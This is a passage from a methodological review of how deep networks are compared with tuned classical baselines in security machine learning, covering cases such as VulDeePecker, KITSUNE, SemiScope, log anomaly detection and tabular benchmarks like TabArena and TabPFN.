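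The CNN's designers reported a grid search for their SVM baseline, but they had fixed the kernel as RBF and γ as 1/200, which left only C to search. Fu and Menzies also ran an SVM with that kernel and γ but no search, and it scored 0.650. The original grid search had therefore improved the score very little. A reader who sees "we tuned the baseline by grid search" needs to know which hyperparameters the grid covered and over what range.

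Fu and Menzies copied the CNN's scores from the original paper and did not rerun or retune the network. With only one published score per measure, they could not test whether the difference from the CNN was statistically significant. The tuned SVM's overall recall was 0.055 higher than the CNN's, about 4.6 standard errors if the 1,600 test pairs are independent, so the choice of test pairs probably doesn't explain the gap. But nobody knows how much the CNN's score varies between random seeds, or how much tuning would have improved it. Fu and Menzies conclude that the tuned SVM is at least comparable to the CNN, which is about as much as the data support.

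The time comparison is also rough, because the two methods ran on different computers. If anything, it understates the difference in tuning time. Training one CNN took 14 hours, so scoring just the first 40 configurations of a differential evolution search would have taken 560 hours, or more than three weeks.

### The same comparison with more data

In *Prediction of Relatedness in Stack Overflow* (2018), Xu, Shirani and colleagues reran both methods on 40,000 pairs of questions. Xu had also led the original CNN study. The team found that the original dataset's creators had mistakenly removed large clusters of linked questions, which left it with a narrow range of topics.

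On the new data, the CNN's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.41 and the tuned SVM's from 0.89 to 0.50. A simpler linear SVM that used only four measures of how similar two texts are scored 0.52. The tuned SVM still beat the CNN, so tuning the baseline had corrected the ranking of the two methods, but it had not revealed that the original dataset was too easy.

The SVM's speed advantage disappeared as well. Its tuning took 38 hours on a computing cluster, while the CNN took 15 hours on a laptop. The training time of a kernel SVM typically grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so a search that takes very little compute on 6,400 pairs can take a lot on a larger set. Many intrusion-detection datasets have millions of flows, which may make a kernel SVM impractical to tune. A linear SVM or boosted trees would be a more realistic baseline for them.

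Training the CNN took about as long with five times as much data. If the two computers were about equally fast, the CNN made only about a fifth as many passes over the larger dataset, and short training could explain part of its 0.09 deficit. Xu and colleagues ran the CNN's released code and describe no new hyperparameter search for it. Even after two re-examinations, only the SVM had received a systematic search.

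### A simple model finds more vulnerable code

Arp and colleagues made similar comparisons in security, including one with VulDeePecker, a recurrent neural network that reads short pieces of source code and predicts whether they contain a vulnerability. They used 39,757 snippets from its published dataset, 26% of them labelled as vulnerable, and trained two alternatives. One was a linear SVM that counts 3-grams, or runs of three consecutive tokens, and ignores their position in the snippet. The other was an ensemble of standard models, such as random forests, built with auto-sklearn, an AutoML program that chooses and tunes classifiers automatically.

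| Model | Parameters | AUC | True-positive rate at 2.9% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
| Linear SVM | 66,000 | 0.986 | 0.963 |
| AutoML ensemble | 850,000 | 0.982 | 0.894 |

Out of 1,000 vulnerable snippets, VulDeePecker would miss 182 and the SVM 37 at the same false-positive rate. The AUCs are nearly identical because AUC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 2.9% make up 2.9% of that range, so a difference there could change the AUC by at most 0.029. Someone who scans a large program can only tolerate a low false-positive rate, so the true-positive rate at that level is more informative than the AUC for this use.

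The AutoML ensemble beat the network by 7.6 points but fell 6.9 points short of the SVM. This result supports both Arp and colleagues' recommendation of AutoML as a minimum standard that a new model should beat and their warning that it can't replace an experienced analyst.

VulDeePecker's ability to process sequences brought no visible benefit on this dataset. An SVM that uses only three tokens at a time scored 14.5 points higher. This gap is large, but Arp and colleagues give only one score per model and report no attempt to retune VulDeePecker. A better-tuned recurrent network might match the SVM, but that would not show that this dataset requires a recurrent network.

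The comparison also casts doubt on the dataset. Detecting a buffer overflow normally requires knowing the buffer's size and how much data the program writes into it. VulDeePecker's preprocessing cuts snippets to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with generic labels such as INT1, which can remove this information. Arp and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to tell whether some snippets contain an overflow. A classifier that labels such snippets correctly must rely on something else, such as coding habits that differ between the two classes.

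Arp and colleagues offer more direct but weaker evidence of such shortcuts. Some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 snippets with a buffer of size 32 are safe. But the three sizes most skewed towards safe code occur only 242 times in total, and generic labels replace the exact sizes in the network's input, so these sizes can't explain the network's overall score. An analysis of which tokens influenced VulDeePecker found that brackets, commas and generic number labels ranked among the most important, which is consistent with shortcuts but hard to interpret.

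If both models rely on shortcuts, the SVM's 96% and the network's 82% are both little evidence of how well the models would perform on real software. A better baseline can reveal this kind of problem, but fixing it requires better data.

### Counting packets

Arp and colleagues also tested KITSUNE, an intrusion detector built from autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reproduces unusual traffic badly, so the size of its error serves as an alarm score. KITSUNE computes 115 features for each packet, feeds them to 12 autoencoders, and passes their errors to a final autoencoder.

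The test data came from a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices, recorded for 119 minutes while the Mirai botnet infected it. Arp and colleagues compared KITSUNE with a rule that counts the packets in a sliding ten-second window. From clean traffic they took the lower quartile Q₁ and the upper quartile Q₃ of this count. The rule raises an alarm when the count falls below Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) or rises above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), the usual limits for outliers in a boxplot. If the quartiles were 200 and 300 packets, the rule would accept counts from 50 to 450.

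| Detector | AUC | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | True-positive rate at zero false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITSUNE | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Boxplot rule | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

This result comes from adding a baseline so simple that a researcher might not think to include it. Better tuning doesn't explain the result, because the boxplot rule uses a standard formula and learns only two quartiles.

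The comparison reveals more about the dataset than about KITSUNE. When the attack begins after 74 minutes, traffic volume changes sharply and all normal activity appears to stop. Almost every packet after that is malicious, so a detector only has to detect the start of the attack. The rule would also raise far more false alarms if normal packets kept arriving in the same ten-second windows as malicious ones. Arp and colleagues expect a real infection to make up only a tiny share of the traffic, and they don't claim that the rule would catch Mirai in practice or that KITSUNE fails against other attacks. The experiment shows that a high score on this recording can't justify a complex detector.

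### The same 100 trials for the control

When a tuned method is compared with an untuned one, the source of any gain is unclear. *SemiScope* (Shu, Xia and He, 2026) measured how much of a gain comes from tuning alone in semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The study did not include deep networks. One common semi-supervised method, self-training, trains a classifier on the labelled examples, adds its most confident predictions to the training set as if they were true labels, and trains again. Another, label propagation, spreads labels to similar examples.

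SemiScope uses 100 trials of Bayesian search to jointly tune how to assign the missing labels, which assigned labels to trust, how to balance the classes, which tree-based classifier to use, and the classifier's hyperparameters. The control also uses 100 trials to search the same classifiers and hyperparameters, but leaves the labelling method at its default settings.

The study covers five security datasets, with ten seeds each and labels for only 10% of the training data. Its main score is the g-measure, the harmonic mean of recall and specificity (the share of benign inputs that raise no alarm), on a scale from 0 to 100.

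| Dataset | Best default method | Control (label propagation, tuned classifier) | SemiScope | Default random forest with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 (intrusions) | 46.3 | 59.1 | 59.0 | 62.7 |
| Drebin (Android malware) | 91.0 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| NSL-KDD (intrusions) | 97.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| Phishing | 92.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 97.4 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 85.4 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 92.3 |

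SemiScope beat the best default method by 0.7 to 12.7 points, and the differences were statistically significant on all five datasets. Most of this gain did not depend on the joint search. When Shu and colleagues applied the same classifier tuning to self-training, the strongest default method, they obtained between 66% and 94% of SemiScope's gain, with a median of 86%.

They then ran equivalence tests between SemiScope and the label-propagation control. With a margin of 1.0 point, the two were equivalent on four datasets, though Drebin only just passed (p = 0.0499). Phishing was inconclusive, with SemiScope ahead by 0.64 points (95% interval 0.09 to 1.26). The result depends heavily on the margin, since none of the five datasets passed at 0.5 points and all of them passed at 1.5.

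The choice of a 1.0 margin is open to criticism. Shu and colleagues say they fixed the test protocol before looking at the outcomes. But they prefer this margin partly because it was the smallest of the three that separated the datasets, which nobody could have known in advance. The margin is also wide for intrusion detection. On UNSW-NB15, SemiScope had a recall of 91.0% and a false-positive rate of 9.7%. Raising the false-positive rate to 11.7% would lower g-measure by only about one point but produce a fifth more false alarms. The claim that classifier tuning accounts for most of the gain doesn't depend on the margin and is better supported.

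The same design would work for a deep network. A team that tunes its new network for 100 trials could also tune an existing classifier for 100 trials, and attribute only the remaining difference in performance to the network.

### Thresholds need equal treatment

Every main method in the SemiScope study, including the defaults, had its decision threshold tuned on validation data, over all values from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. Across 170 SemiScope runs, the chosen threshold averaged 0.20 and was below the usual default of 0.5 in 99% of runs.

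Low thresholds make sense here because attacks are rare. Suppose a share q of all inputs are attacks, and a classifier correctly estimates the probability p that each input is one. Raising an alarm on inputs with probability p increases recall in proportion to p/q and reduces specificity in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − q). The gain exceeds the loss exactly when p is above q. The average of recall and specificity is therefore highest when the threshold equals q, which was 12% to 20% in these datasets. The g-measure is highest at a similar threshold when recall and specificity are close to each other.

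If a team tunes the threshold of its network but leaves a baseline at 0.5, the baseline will miss many attacks that it had ranked correctly, and the network will look better by comparison. The study's AutoML baseline, FLAML, may be an example. It scored 66.6 on Phishing, while a default random forest using the same kind of assigned labels scored 87.7. FLAML had only 60 seconds to search, and the protocol description lists it as an exception to the shared procedure, which included threshold tuning. Shu and colleagues suggest another cause, that FLAML treated wrongly assigned labels as true. Any of these could explain the low score, so it is weak evidence about FLAML itself.

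Tuning thresholds on both sides doesn't remove every problem with a single score. SemiScope's largest gain, 12.7 points, was on CIC-IDS-2017:

| Method on CIC-IDS-2017 | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall minus false-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best default | 31.6% | 13.2% | 18.4 points | 61.9 |
| SemiScope | 57.9% | 39.4% | 18.5 points | 64.8 |

SemiScope caught more attacks but raised three times as many false alarms, so the difference between its detection rate and false-alarm rate barely changed. It scored higher mainly because its recall and specificity were more balanced, which raises their harmonic mean. The default forest's scores may have been so extreme that no threshold above 0.05 could produce this balance. On UNSW-NB15, however, the difference between the two rates rose from 72.6 to 81.3 points, so the tuned model was clearly better at separating attacks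 from normal traffic on that dataset.

### When tuning barely matters

Shu and colleagues also tuned random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM with labels for all the training data. A search of 100 trials changed their average g-measures by between −0.5 and +0.3 points. On UNSW-NB15, for example, the random forest fell from 92.3 to 92.0. With 10% of the labels, tuning had raised scores by several points on the same dataset.

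The paper doesn't explain this difference, but there are several likely reasons. The default models already had tuned thresholds, so the search couldn't gain anything by tuning them. Default settings for tree methods also tend to work well when labels are plentiful and correct. With few labels, the classifier trains partly on guessed labels, and a forest with fully grown trees can memorise the wrong guesses, so limiting tree size helps. The search also allowed at most 100 leaves per tree, while scikit-learn's default forest has no limit, so it couldn't select the default settings even if they were best.

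An untuned baseline is therefore not always weak. A deep network that clearly beats default LightGBM on a large, fully labelled dataset, with both models' thresholds tuned, would probably also beat a tuned LightGBM. An SVM with default settings is a less reliable baseline, since tuning raised its score on Stack Overflow from 0.656 to 0.899.

### Tuning the classifier or the data

The most important choices sometimes come before the classifier. In *Better Security Bug Report Classification via Hyperparameter Optimization*, Shu, Xia and colleagues (2019) looked for reports of security problems among bug reports from five software projects. Such reports are very rare. In the Chromium browser project, they make up 77 of the 20,970 training reports, about 0.4%.

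FARSEC, an earlier system, used five classifiers with default settings and several filters that removed misleading reports. Shu and colleagues tested two improvements on 40 combinations of project and filter: tuning the classifiers by differential evolution, and rebalancing the training data with SMOTE, which deletes some examples of the common class and creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. They also tuned SMOTE's settings by differential evolution. Rebalancing ranked above classifier tuning in 27 of the 40 cases, tied with it in nine, and ranked below it in four.

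These rankings consider only recall. The cost in false alarms is easier to see for 10,000 reports with the same share of security problems as the Chromium training data, or about 37. The rates below are the published ones for Chromium without a filter:

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Security reports found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARSEC, default classifier | 15.7% | 0.2% | 6 | 20 |
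| Tuned classifier | 46.9% | 6.8% | 17 | 677 |
| Tuned rebalancing | 73.9% | 17.8% | 27 | 1,773 |

Shu and colleagues call the increase in false alarms minor, but about a quarter of FARSEC's alarms are correct in this example, compared with about one in 66 after tuned rebalancing. That rate might be acceptable if missing a security report would do serious harm, but tuned rebalancing isn't obviously a better detector. Rebalancing the training data makes a classifier give higher scores to the rare class, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The study describes no threshold tuning for the tuned classifiers, so some of the apparent advantage of tuning the data could come from a threshold that was too high for those classifiers.

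The comparison with FARSEC also mixes tuning with a change of software, since FARSEC's results came from the Weka package and the new ones from scikit-learn. And some test sets are tiny. The recalls for one project, Wicket, are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that its test data contain only six security reports, so finding one more would raise recall by 17 points.

A follow-up, *How to Better Distinguish Security Bug Reports* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2019), tuned the classifier and the preprocessing together. Compared with FARSEC, median recall rose from 21.5% to 66.7%, and median false alarms rose from 8% to 24%. The first study had reached a median recall of 63% with 18% false alarms. The medians from the two tuning studies both correspond to a g-measure of about 71, so in this rough comparison the joint search mostly traded more false alarms for more recall. Comparisons with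 deep networks should therefore include scaling, rebalancing and the threshold in the baseline's search, and report both kinds of error.

### When the network keeps its lead

A deep model can also beat a well-tuned baseline. *Easy over Hard* influenced how later researchers built their comparisons, including the one in *On Using Machine Learning to Identify Knowledge in API Reference Documentation* (2019). The task was to identify the kinds of knowledge in programming documentation, where one passage can contain several kinds. The baseline SVMs were trained according to Fu and Menzies' suggestions, and the deep model still beat them on every reported measure. It used word representations learned from Stack Overflow, so if the SVMs lacked them, some of the lead may come from better input. The same paper describes an earlier study of 1,700 code elements in which tuned classical models were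 more accurate than deep ones and took less computation.

Tuning both models equally can even put the network ahead. In the sentiment experiment from *Show Your Work*, described earlier, the CNN overtook logistic regression only after about ten trials each. A re-examination that tuned only the logistic regression would not have shown this.

The re-examinations of the Stack Overflow CNN, VulDeePecker and KITSUNE all went against the network, but they can't show how often this happens. Fu and Menzies chose a study with public data, a baseline they could reproduce and a reported training time. Arp and colleagues chose examples from their own research areas to demonstrate particular mistakes, and acknowledge that this selection was biased. Researchers may also be less inclined to publish a re-examination that confirms the original result. Even if these were a random sample of published claims,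 three failures out of three would imply, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 37% of such claims fail, because 0.37³ is about 0.05.

The three cases mainly show what can go wrong. On Stack Overflow, the original search never varied the kernel or γ. On the VulDeePecker and KITSUNE data, much simpler models could score very well. A reader can check a new paper for both problems without rerunning anything, by looking up which hyperparameters the baseline's search covered and whether the researchers tried a linear model or a one-feature rule.

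## Comparisons in which both sides were tuned

Tuning both the network and the baseline takes far more computing than retuning the baseline alone, and even studies that do so rarely give the two sides equal search budgets.

### A study of system logs

Programs write log messages as they run, and an unusual sequence of messages can reveal a fault or an attack. *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (Ali, Boufaied and colleagues, 2023) compared classical and deep detectors on seven public log datasets. The anomalies are mainly faults, such as full disks and lost connections, so the study is only indirectly relevant to security.

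The supervised detectors, which learn from labelled normal and anomalous sequences, were an RBF SVM, a random forest and three neural networks. The networks were a plain LSTM; LogRobust, which processes a sequence in both directions and gives some events more weight than others; and NeuralLog, a transformer. A parser first reduced each message to a template by removing its variable parts, such as numbers. NeuralLog ran once on these templates and once on the raw messages, the input its designers intended. The random forest received an average of the word vectors for all events in a sequence, which is 300 numbers and doesn't preserve the order of the events.

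Ali and colleagues ran a grid search for every method:

| Method | Settings varied | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | four values of C (1 to 1,000), four of γ (0.0001 to 0.1) | 16 |
| Random forest | number of trees (10 to 100) | 10 |
| One-class SVM | nine values of its regularisation setting ν, four of γ | 36 |
| Each network | three optimisers, three batch sizes, four training lengths (10 to 150 epochs) | 36 |

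They trained the supervised detectors on 70% of the data, used another 10% to choose the configuration, and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated every run five times and averaged the scores. The whole search took 54,210 runs and about 5.3 years of computing time.

Each network got 36 trials, the SVM 16 and the forest 10. I doubt that the extra trials made the networks better tuned than the classical classifiers, because the networks' grid left out the learning rate and the width of the layers. The forest was practically untuned too, since its grid varied only the number of trees, which only needs to be large enough. Some of the grids were also too narrow. The best C for the SVM was 1,000, the largest value tried, on five of the seven datasets, and NeuralLog on raw messages did best with the maximum of 150 epochs on six, so even larger values might have worked better.

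The test F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Dataset | SVM | Random forest | LSTM | LogRobust | NeuralLog, raw | NeuralLog, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS (file system) | 99.56 | 99.78 | 98.53 | 99.74 | 98.31 | 95.60 |
| Hadoop (computing cluster) | 90.56 | 89.76 | 90.56 | 90.56 | 90.91 | 90.91 |
| F-dataset (cloud platform) | 89.82 | 96.58 | 76.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hades (data processing) | 93.88 | 72.73 | 83.11 | 68.50 | 84.00 | 49.26 |
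| BGL (supercomputer) | 94.88 | 85.46 | 90.39 | 97.59 | 99.94 | 99.21 |
| Thunderbird (supercomputer) | 99.10 | 98.24 | 98.96 | 99.91 | 99.98 | 99.97 |
| Spirit (supercomputer) | 97.70 | 91.49 | 95.57 | 97.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 |

Networks did best on all three supercomputer logs, and the six detectors ranked in the same order each time. On BGL, the SVM and both versions of NeuralLog used the same windows of 15 messages. Of every 1,000 anomalous windows, the SVM missed about 76 and NeuralLog on raw messages missed about one. NeuralLog also raised fewer false alarms. The test set held more than 5,000 anomalous windows, so the choice of test data is unlikely to explain this gap. Access to the raw text doesn't explain it either, because NeuralLog scored 99.21 on templates, more than four points above the SVM.

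The results on the other four datasets are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. On Hadoop, 83% of the sequences are anomalous, so a detector that always raises an alarm gets an F1 of about 90.7. The six detectors tied there because none of them had learned much. Five misclassified every normal sequence, and the forest misclassified 97% of them. On Hades, the SVM's test set contained only about 26 anomalous windows, so each one it missed lowered recall by nearly four points. On HDFS, only 0.22 points separate the top three detectors.

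F-dataset looks like the clearest win for classical methods. LogRobust and both versions of NeuralLog found no anomalies there under any of their 36 configurations. The dataset's small total size, 1,640 sequences, seems a better explanation than the small number of anomalies, which Ali and colleagues blame. F-dataset has 451 anomalous sequences and Hades has at most 139, yet NeuralLog on raw messages reached 84.00 on Hades. On Hadoop, which has only 978 sequences in total, NeuralLog also gave nearly every sequence the same label. Either a transformer cannot learn this task from so few examples, or training failed in a way that a different learning rate would have fixed. The study never varied the learning rate, so it is unclear which.

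Window size also complicates the comparison. Four of the logs have no natural sessions, so the researchers cut them into windows of nine sizes, from 10 to 300 messages. They ran the final tests at every size and reported each method's best result, so that result was picked from up to nine runs on the test data. They also sometimes used different test sets for different methods. On Thunderbird, 35% of the SVM's windows were anomalous, compared with 21% for NeuralLog on raw messages.

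Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in F1 between the six detectors (p = 0.88) and conclude that accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Their Kruskal-Wallis test doesn't account for all the detectors having run on the same datasets. A Friedman test on the scores above does, and it isn't significant either (p ≈ 0.4). But with seven datasets, neither test has much power, and pooling the datasets hides the networks' consistent lead on the supercomputer logs.

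### Training time and sensitivity to settings

Of the six detectors in the table, the random forest has the worst average rank (4.3) and NeuralLog on raw messages has the best (2.4). Ali and colleagues recommend the forest anyway because it trains quickly and depends little on its settings.

Speed is a strong argument for the classical classifiers. Retraining on HDFS took 96 seconds for the forest, 398 seconds for the SVM, and 57,497 seconds (16 hours) for NeuralLog on raw messages. About 600 forests could be trained during one NeuralLog run, so if the tuning budget were set in hours, the forest could have had a far larger search than any network.

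The argument from stability is weaker. On HDFS, the forest's F1 stayed between 99.27 and 99.33 across its ten configurations, while LogRobust ranged from 0 to 99.34 and the LSTM from 4.84 to 98.51. But the forest's grid contained no settings that could lower its F1 much, whereas the networks' grid included runs of only ten epochs and three quite different optimisers. The SVM's grid did vary its two important settings, and on F-dataset its F1 ranged from 0 to 71.43. The forest might also have looked less stable if its grid had included bad values for tree depth or minimum node size.

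### Detectors that learn from one class

Labelled anomalies are scarce in practice, so Ali and colleagues also tested three detectors that train only on the more common class, usually the normal sequences. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the training examples and flags whatever falls outside it. DeepLog, an LSTM, predicts the next log event and flags events that don't match its predictions. Logs2Graphs turns each sequence into a graph and applies a graph neural network to it. All three had 36 configurations, so the number of trials was equal in this comparison.

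The networks did well in this comparison. Logs2Graphs beat the one-class SVM by 90.17 to 60.16 on BGL and by 95.33 to 79.91 on Spirit, and DeepLog beat it by 81.16 to 55.09 on HDFS. The one-class SVM came first only on F-dataset, where it scored 77.33 by flagging every sequence. The study also reports an F1 of 90.55 for Logs2Graphs on Thunderbird, but the reported precision of 87.44 and recall of 17.22 would give about 29, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

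These are large wins at equal trial counts, but they don't make the networks good detectors in absolute terms, since most of the supervised methods scored higher on most datasets. The window sizes differed again. On BGL, Logs2Graphs used windows of 200 messages and the one-class SVM used windows of 50.

### Equal data without equal tuning

A comparison can use the same data for every model without tuning any of them. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) trained four tree ensembles and three networks on the same features and the same five folds of four intrusion-detection datasets. The networks were a multilayer perceptron and two designs for tabular data, which has fixed columns of features. Of these two, TabNet learns which columns to attend to, while FT-Transformer turns each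 column into a vector and combines the vectors with a transformer.

| Dataset | Best tree ensemble, F1 | Best network, F1 | Lead of the trees, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 98.79 (XGBoost) | 98.07 (FT-Transformer) | 0.7 |
| CICIDS-2017 | 99.89 (LightGBM) | 99.19 (FT-Transformer) | 0.7 |
| CICIDS-2018 | 73.48 (random forest) | 72.29 (FT-Transformer) | 1.2 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 99.33 (XGBoost) | 98.82 (TabNet and FT-Transformer) | 0.5 |

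Bouke and colleagues write that a fair comparison requires identical training data, splits, preprocessing and metrics. They don't list tuning, and they describe no hyperparameter search for any of the seven models. LightGBM had 300 trees, a learning rate of 0.05 and 63 leaves per tree, and the random forest had 200 trees with a maximum depth of 20. The perceptron and TabNet used early stopping, with part of the training data set aside for validation. They give no stopping rule for FT-Transformer, the strongest network.

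Identical preprocessing may have hurt the networks. The shared pipeline filled in missing values and clipped extreme ones, and the paper mentions no rescaling. Trees work equally well on features of any scale, but networks usually don't, unless the software rescales the features internally. This may partly explain why the perceptron scored only 94.49 on CICIDS-2017.

Some of the models gave extra weight to the rarer class and others didn't, which changes how they trade missed attacks against false alarms. But differences in decision thresholds don't explain the trees' lead, because the best tree ensemble also had the larger area under the precision-recall curve on all four datasets, for example 0.583 against 0.548 on CICIDS-2018. The F1 gaps also understate the practical difference. On CICIDS-2017, where the gap was 0.7 points, LightGBM raised 184 false alarms and FT-Transformer raised about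 1,730 on the same 182,000 benign flows.

Tuning might still shrink or reverse a lead of about one point. In the SemiScope study, 100 trials barely changed the scores of tree ensembles trained on fully labelled data. But in the log study, settings often moved a network's F1 by ten points or more, so the networks probably had more to gain from a search. Bouke and colleagues say their ranking applies to the architectures and settings they tested, not to deep models on flow data in general. They also warn that random folds put flows from the same attack campaign into both training and test data, which inflates the scores.

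### Malware features

The standard tabular data for malware come from EMBER, a public collection of expert-designed features of Windows programs. These features include header fields, byte histograms, and details of each file's sections and text strings. *Evaluating Ensemble and Deep Learning Models for Static Malware Detection* (Abedin and Mehrub, 2025) compared seven classical methods with TabNet on 600,000 labelled files. LightGBM and XGBoost did best, with accuracies above 96%.

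Abedin and Mehrub ran the classical methods with largely default settings. They trained TabNet in one fixed configuration, with a learning rate of 0.002, batches of 4,096, and up to 500 epochs with a patience of 20. This gave TabNet plenty of time to train, but they did not search for a better learning rate or architecture. They fairly conclude that TabNet needs further tuning. They also conclude that boosted trees are the most reliable choice, but results from one untuned network are not enough to support that.

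The published baselines for EMBER can be just as weak. *EMBER2024* (2025), a newer version of the collection, includes LightGBM models that its creators deliberately left untuned to leave room for improvement. According to a summary in *Efficient Malware Detection with Optimized Learning on High-Dimensional Features* (2025), an earlier study used automated tuning to raise LightGBM's detection rate on the 2018 data from 86.8% to 90%, which cut missed malware by about a quarter. A network that beats the published LightGBM score by a similar margin may therefore have beaten only LightGBM's default settings.

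*Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) tuned its classical classifiers, four kinds of tree ensemble, with the AutoML program FLAML and reported detection rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. Boosted trees were again the most reliable. The paper left more complex deep networks to future work, so its results don't show whether a tuned network would have done better.

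### Larger benchmarks on tabular data

Flow records and EMBER features are tables, so general benchmarks on tabular data are relevant to security. These benchmarks also use much larger hyperparameter searches than most security papers. In *Why Do Tree-based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Tabular Data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that tree-based models did better. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023), McElfresh and colleagues found that the difference was often negligible, and that light tuning of boosted trees often mattered more than the choice between trees and networks.

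*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continually updated benchmark whose first version covered 16 models and took about 15 years of computing time. For most models, the team evaluated the default configuration and 200 random ones, each with 8-fold cross-validation, so one model required 201 × 8 = 1,608 training runs per train-test split. Each dataset had 9 or 30 splits. Where possible, the team agreed on the search ranges with each model's designers, which reduces the risk that someone unfamiliar with a method tunes it badly.

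| Benchmark | Configurations per model | Datasets | Datasets that pass TabArena's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 400 | 47 | 12 |
| McElfresh and colleagues | 30, within 10 hours | 196 | 13 |
| Erickson and colleagues | 201, up to 1 hour each | 51 | 51 |

Most of the older datasets were duplicates, very small, not really tabular, or unsuitable for a random split. Some of the change in results since 2022 may therefore come from better data as well as better networks.

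Erickson and colleagues found that the best networks equalled or beat boosted trees after both tuning and ensembling. Ensembling here means keeping many of the configurations from the tuning search and averaging their predictions, with weights chosen on validation data. It adds little training because the search has already trained the models, but it slows prediction.

As with repeated runs that share a split, averaging models helps less when their errors are strongly correlated. At a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models cuts the variance by 45%, but at 0.9 it cuts it by only 9%. Networks with different settings and initial weights may disagree more than boosted trees do, and a random forest is already an average of many trees. This would explain why networks gain so much from ensembling.

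A paper that compares one tuned network with one tuned boosted-tree model might therefore find that the trees do better, while a paper that ensembles each kind of model might find that the networks do better, even if both papers used the same 201 trials. The hardware in TabArena also differed, since some of the networks ran on GPUs and the trees ran on CPUs, with the same limit of one hour per configuration.

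Networks can also start from better default settings. RealMLP, one of the perceptrons in TabArena, comes with defaults that its designers tuned across many datasets. A security researcher who uses it benefits from that tuning, much as an SVM user benefits from decades of experience with C and γ. Many security papers instead use an untuned perceptron with arbitrary settings, which is a poor substitute for RealMLP.

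TabArena's results don't transfer directly to intrusion detection. The benchmark covers datasets with 500 to 250,000 training rows and excludes data that change over time. Flow datasets often have millions of rows, and both attacks and normal traffic change over time.

### Pretrained tabular models

The strongest recent results for neural networks on tabular data come from pretrained models such as TabPFN, a transformer trained on a huge number of artificial datasets. A researcher gives it the labelled training rows and the new rows, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass. Its weights stay fixed, so it needs no training on the new data and often no hyperparameter search.

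In TabArena's first version, pretrained models already led on small datasets without tuning. One of them, TabPFN, could handle at most 10,000 training rows, 500 features and 10 classes in the version tested. By May 2026, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), the benchmark included seven pretrained models, up from three.

In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers report that one pass of the new model beats every other model on TabArena, including tuned and ensembled ones. They measure this in Elo points, a rating based on wins and losses, in which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

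1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%. On one subset of the benchmark, a slower version of TabPFN-3 that does extra computation at prediction time won more than 99% of its comparisons with tuned and ensembled LightGBM and XGBoost. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which followed within months, reports leads over TabPFN-3 of 136 points on one leaderboard and 505 on another.

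Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins but not by how much, so a model that is better by 0.0001 on every dataset gets a very high rating. Direct scores show the gain more clearly. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 classification datasets, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.010 to 0.047. TabPFN still led on average when the researchers manipulated the data in eight ways, several of which imitate an attacker poisoning the training set. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

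Tree-based classifiers still outperform neural networks on some data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost and LightGBM on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 was ahead on four, mostly by small margins. XGBoost led on two collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759, and both gaps were several times the reported standard deviations.

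Security tests of these models are at an earlier stage. *Optimizing IoT Intrusion Detection with Tabular Foundation Models for Smart City Forensics* (2026) compares TabPFN 2.5 with a random forest and gradient boosting. The boosting model had 100 trees of depth 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, which are scikit-learn's defaults, so any lead TabPFN has over it could be due to a lack of tuning. TabPFN also receives only a sample of the data when there are more than 10,000 rows, which could favour the two tree-based models.

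Speed can also be a problem. In *Memory-Based Malware Detection under Limited Data Conditions* (2026), TabPFN took 40 to 67 seconds to sort samples into 15 classes, while XGBoost took about one second. The paper attributes this mostly to an extension of TabPFN that is still under development. Even so, a model that rereads the training data at prediction time shifts some computation from training to use, which may make it too slow for an intrusion detector that has to handle thousands of flows per second.

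### Inputs that are not tables

The case for neural networks is stronger when the input is a sequence, because a table of summary features may leave out the information that matters. A flow record typically stores the mean and standard deviation of packet sizes. These are the same for a connection that sends packets of 100, 100, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes and one that sends 100, 1,500, 100 and 1,500, so no classifier can separate the two from these features alone. A network that reads the packets in order can separate them, and so can an SVM if someone thinks to add a feature for the order.

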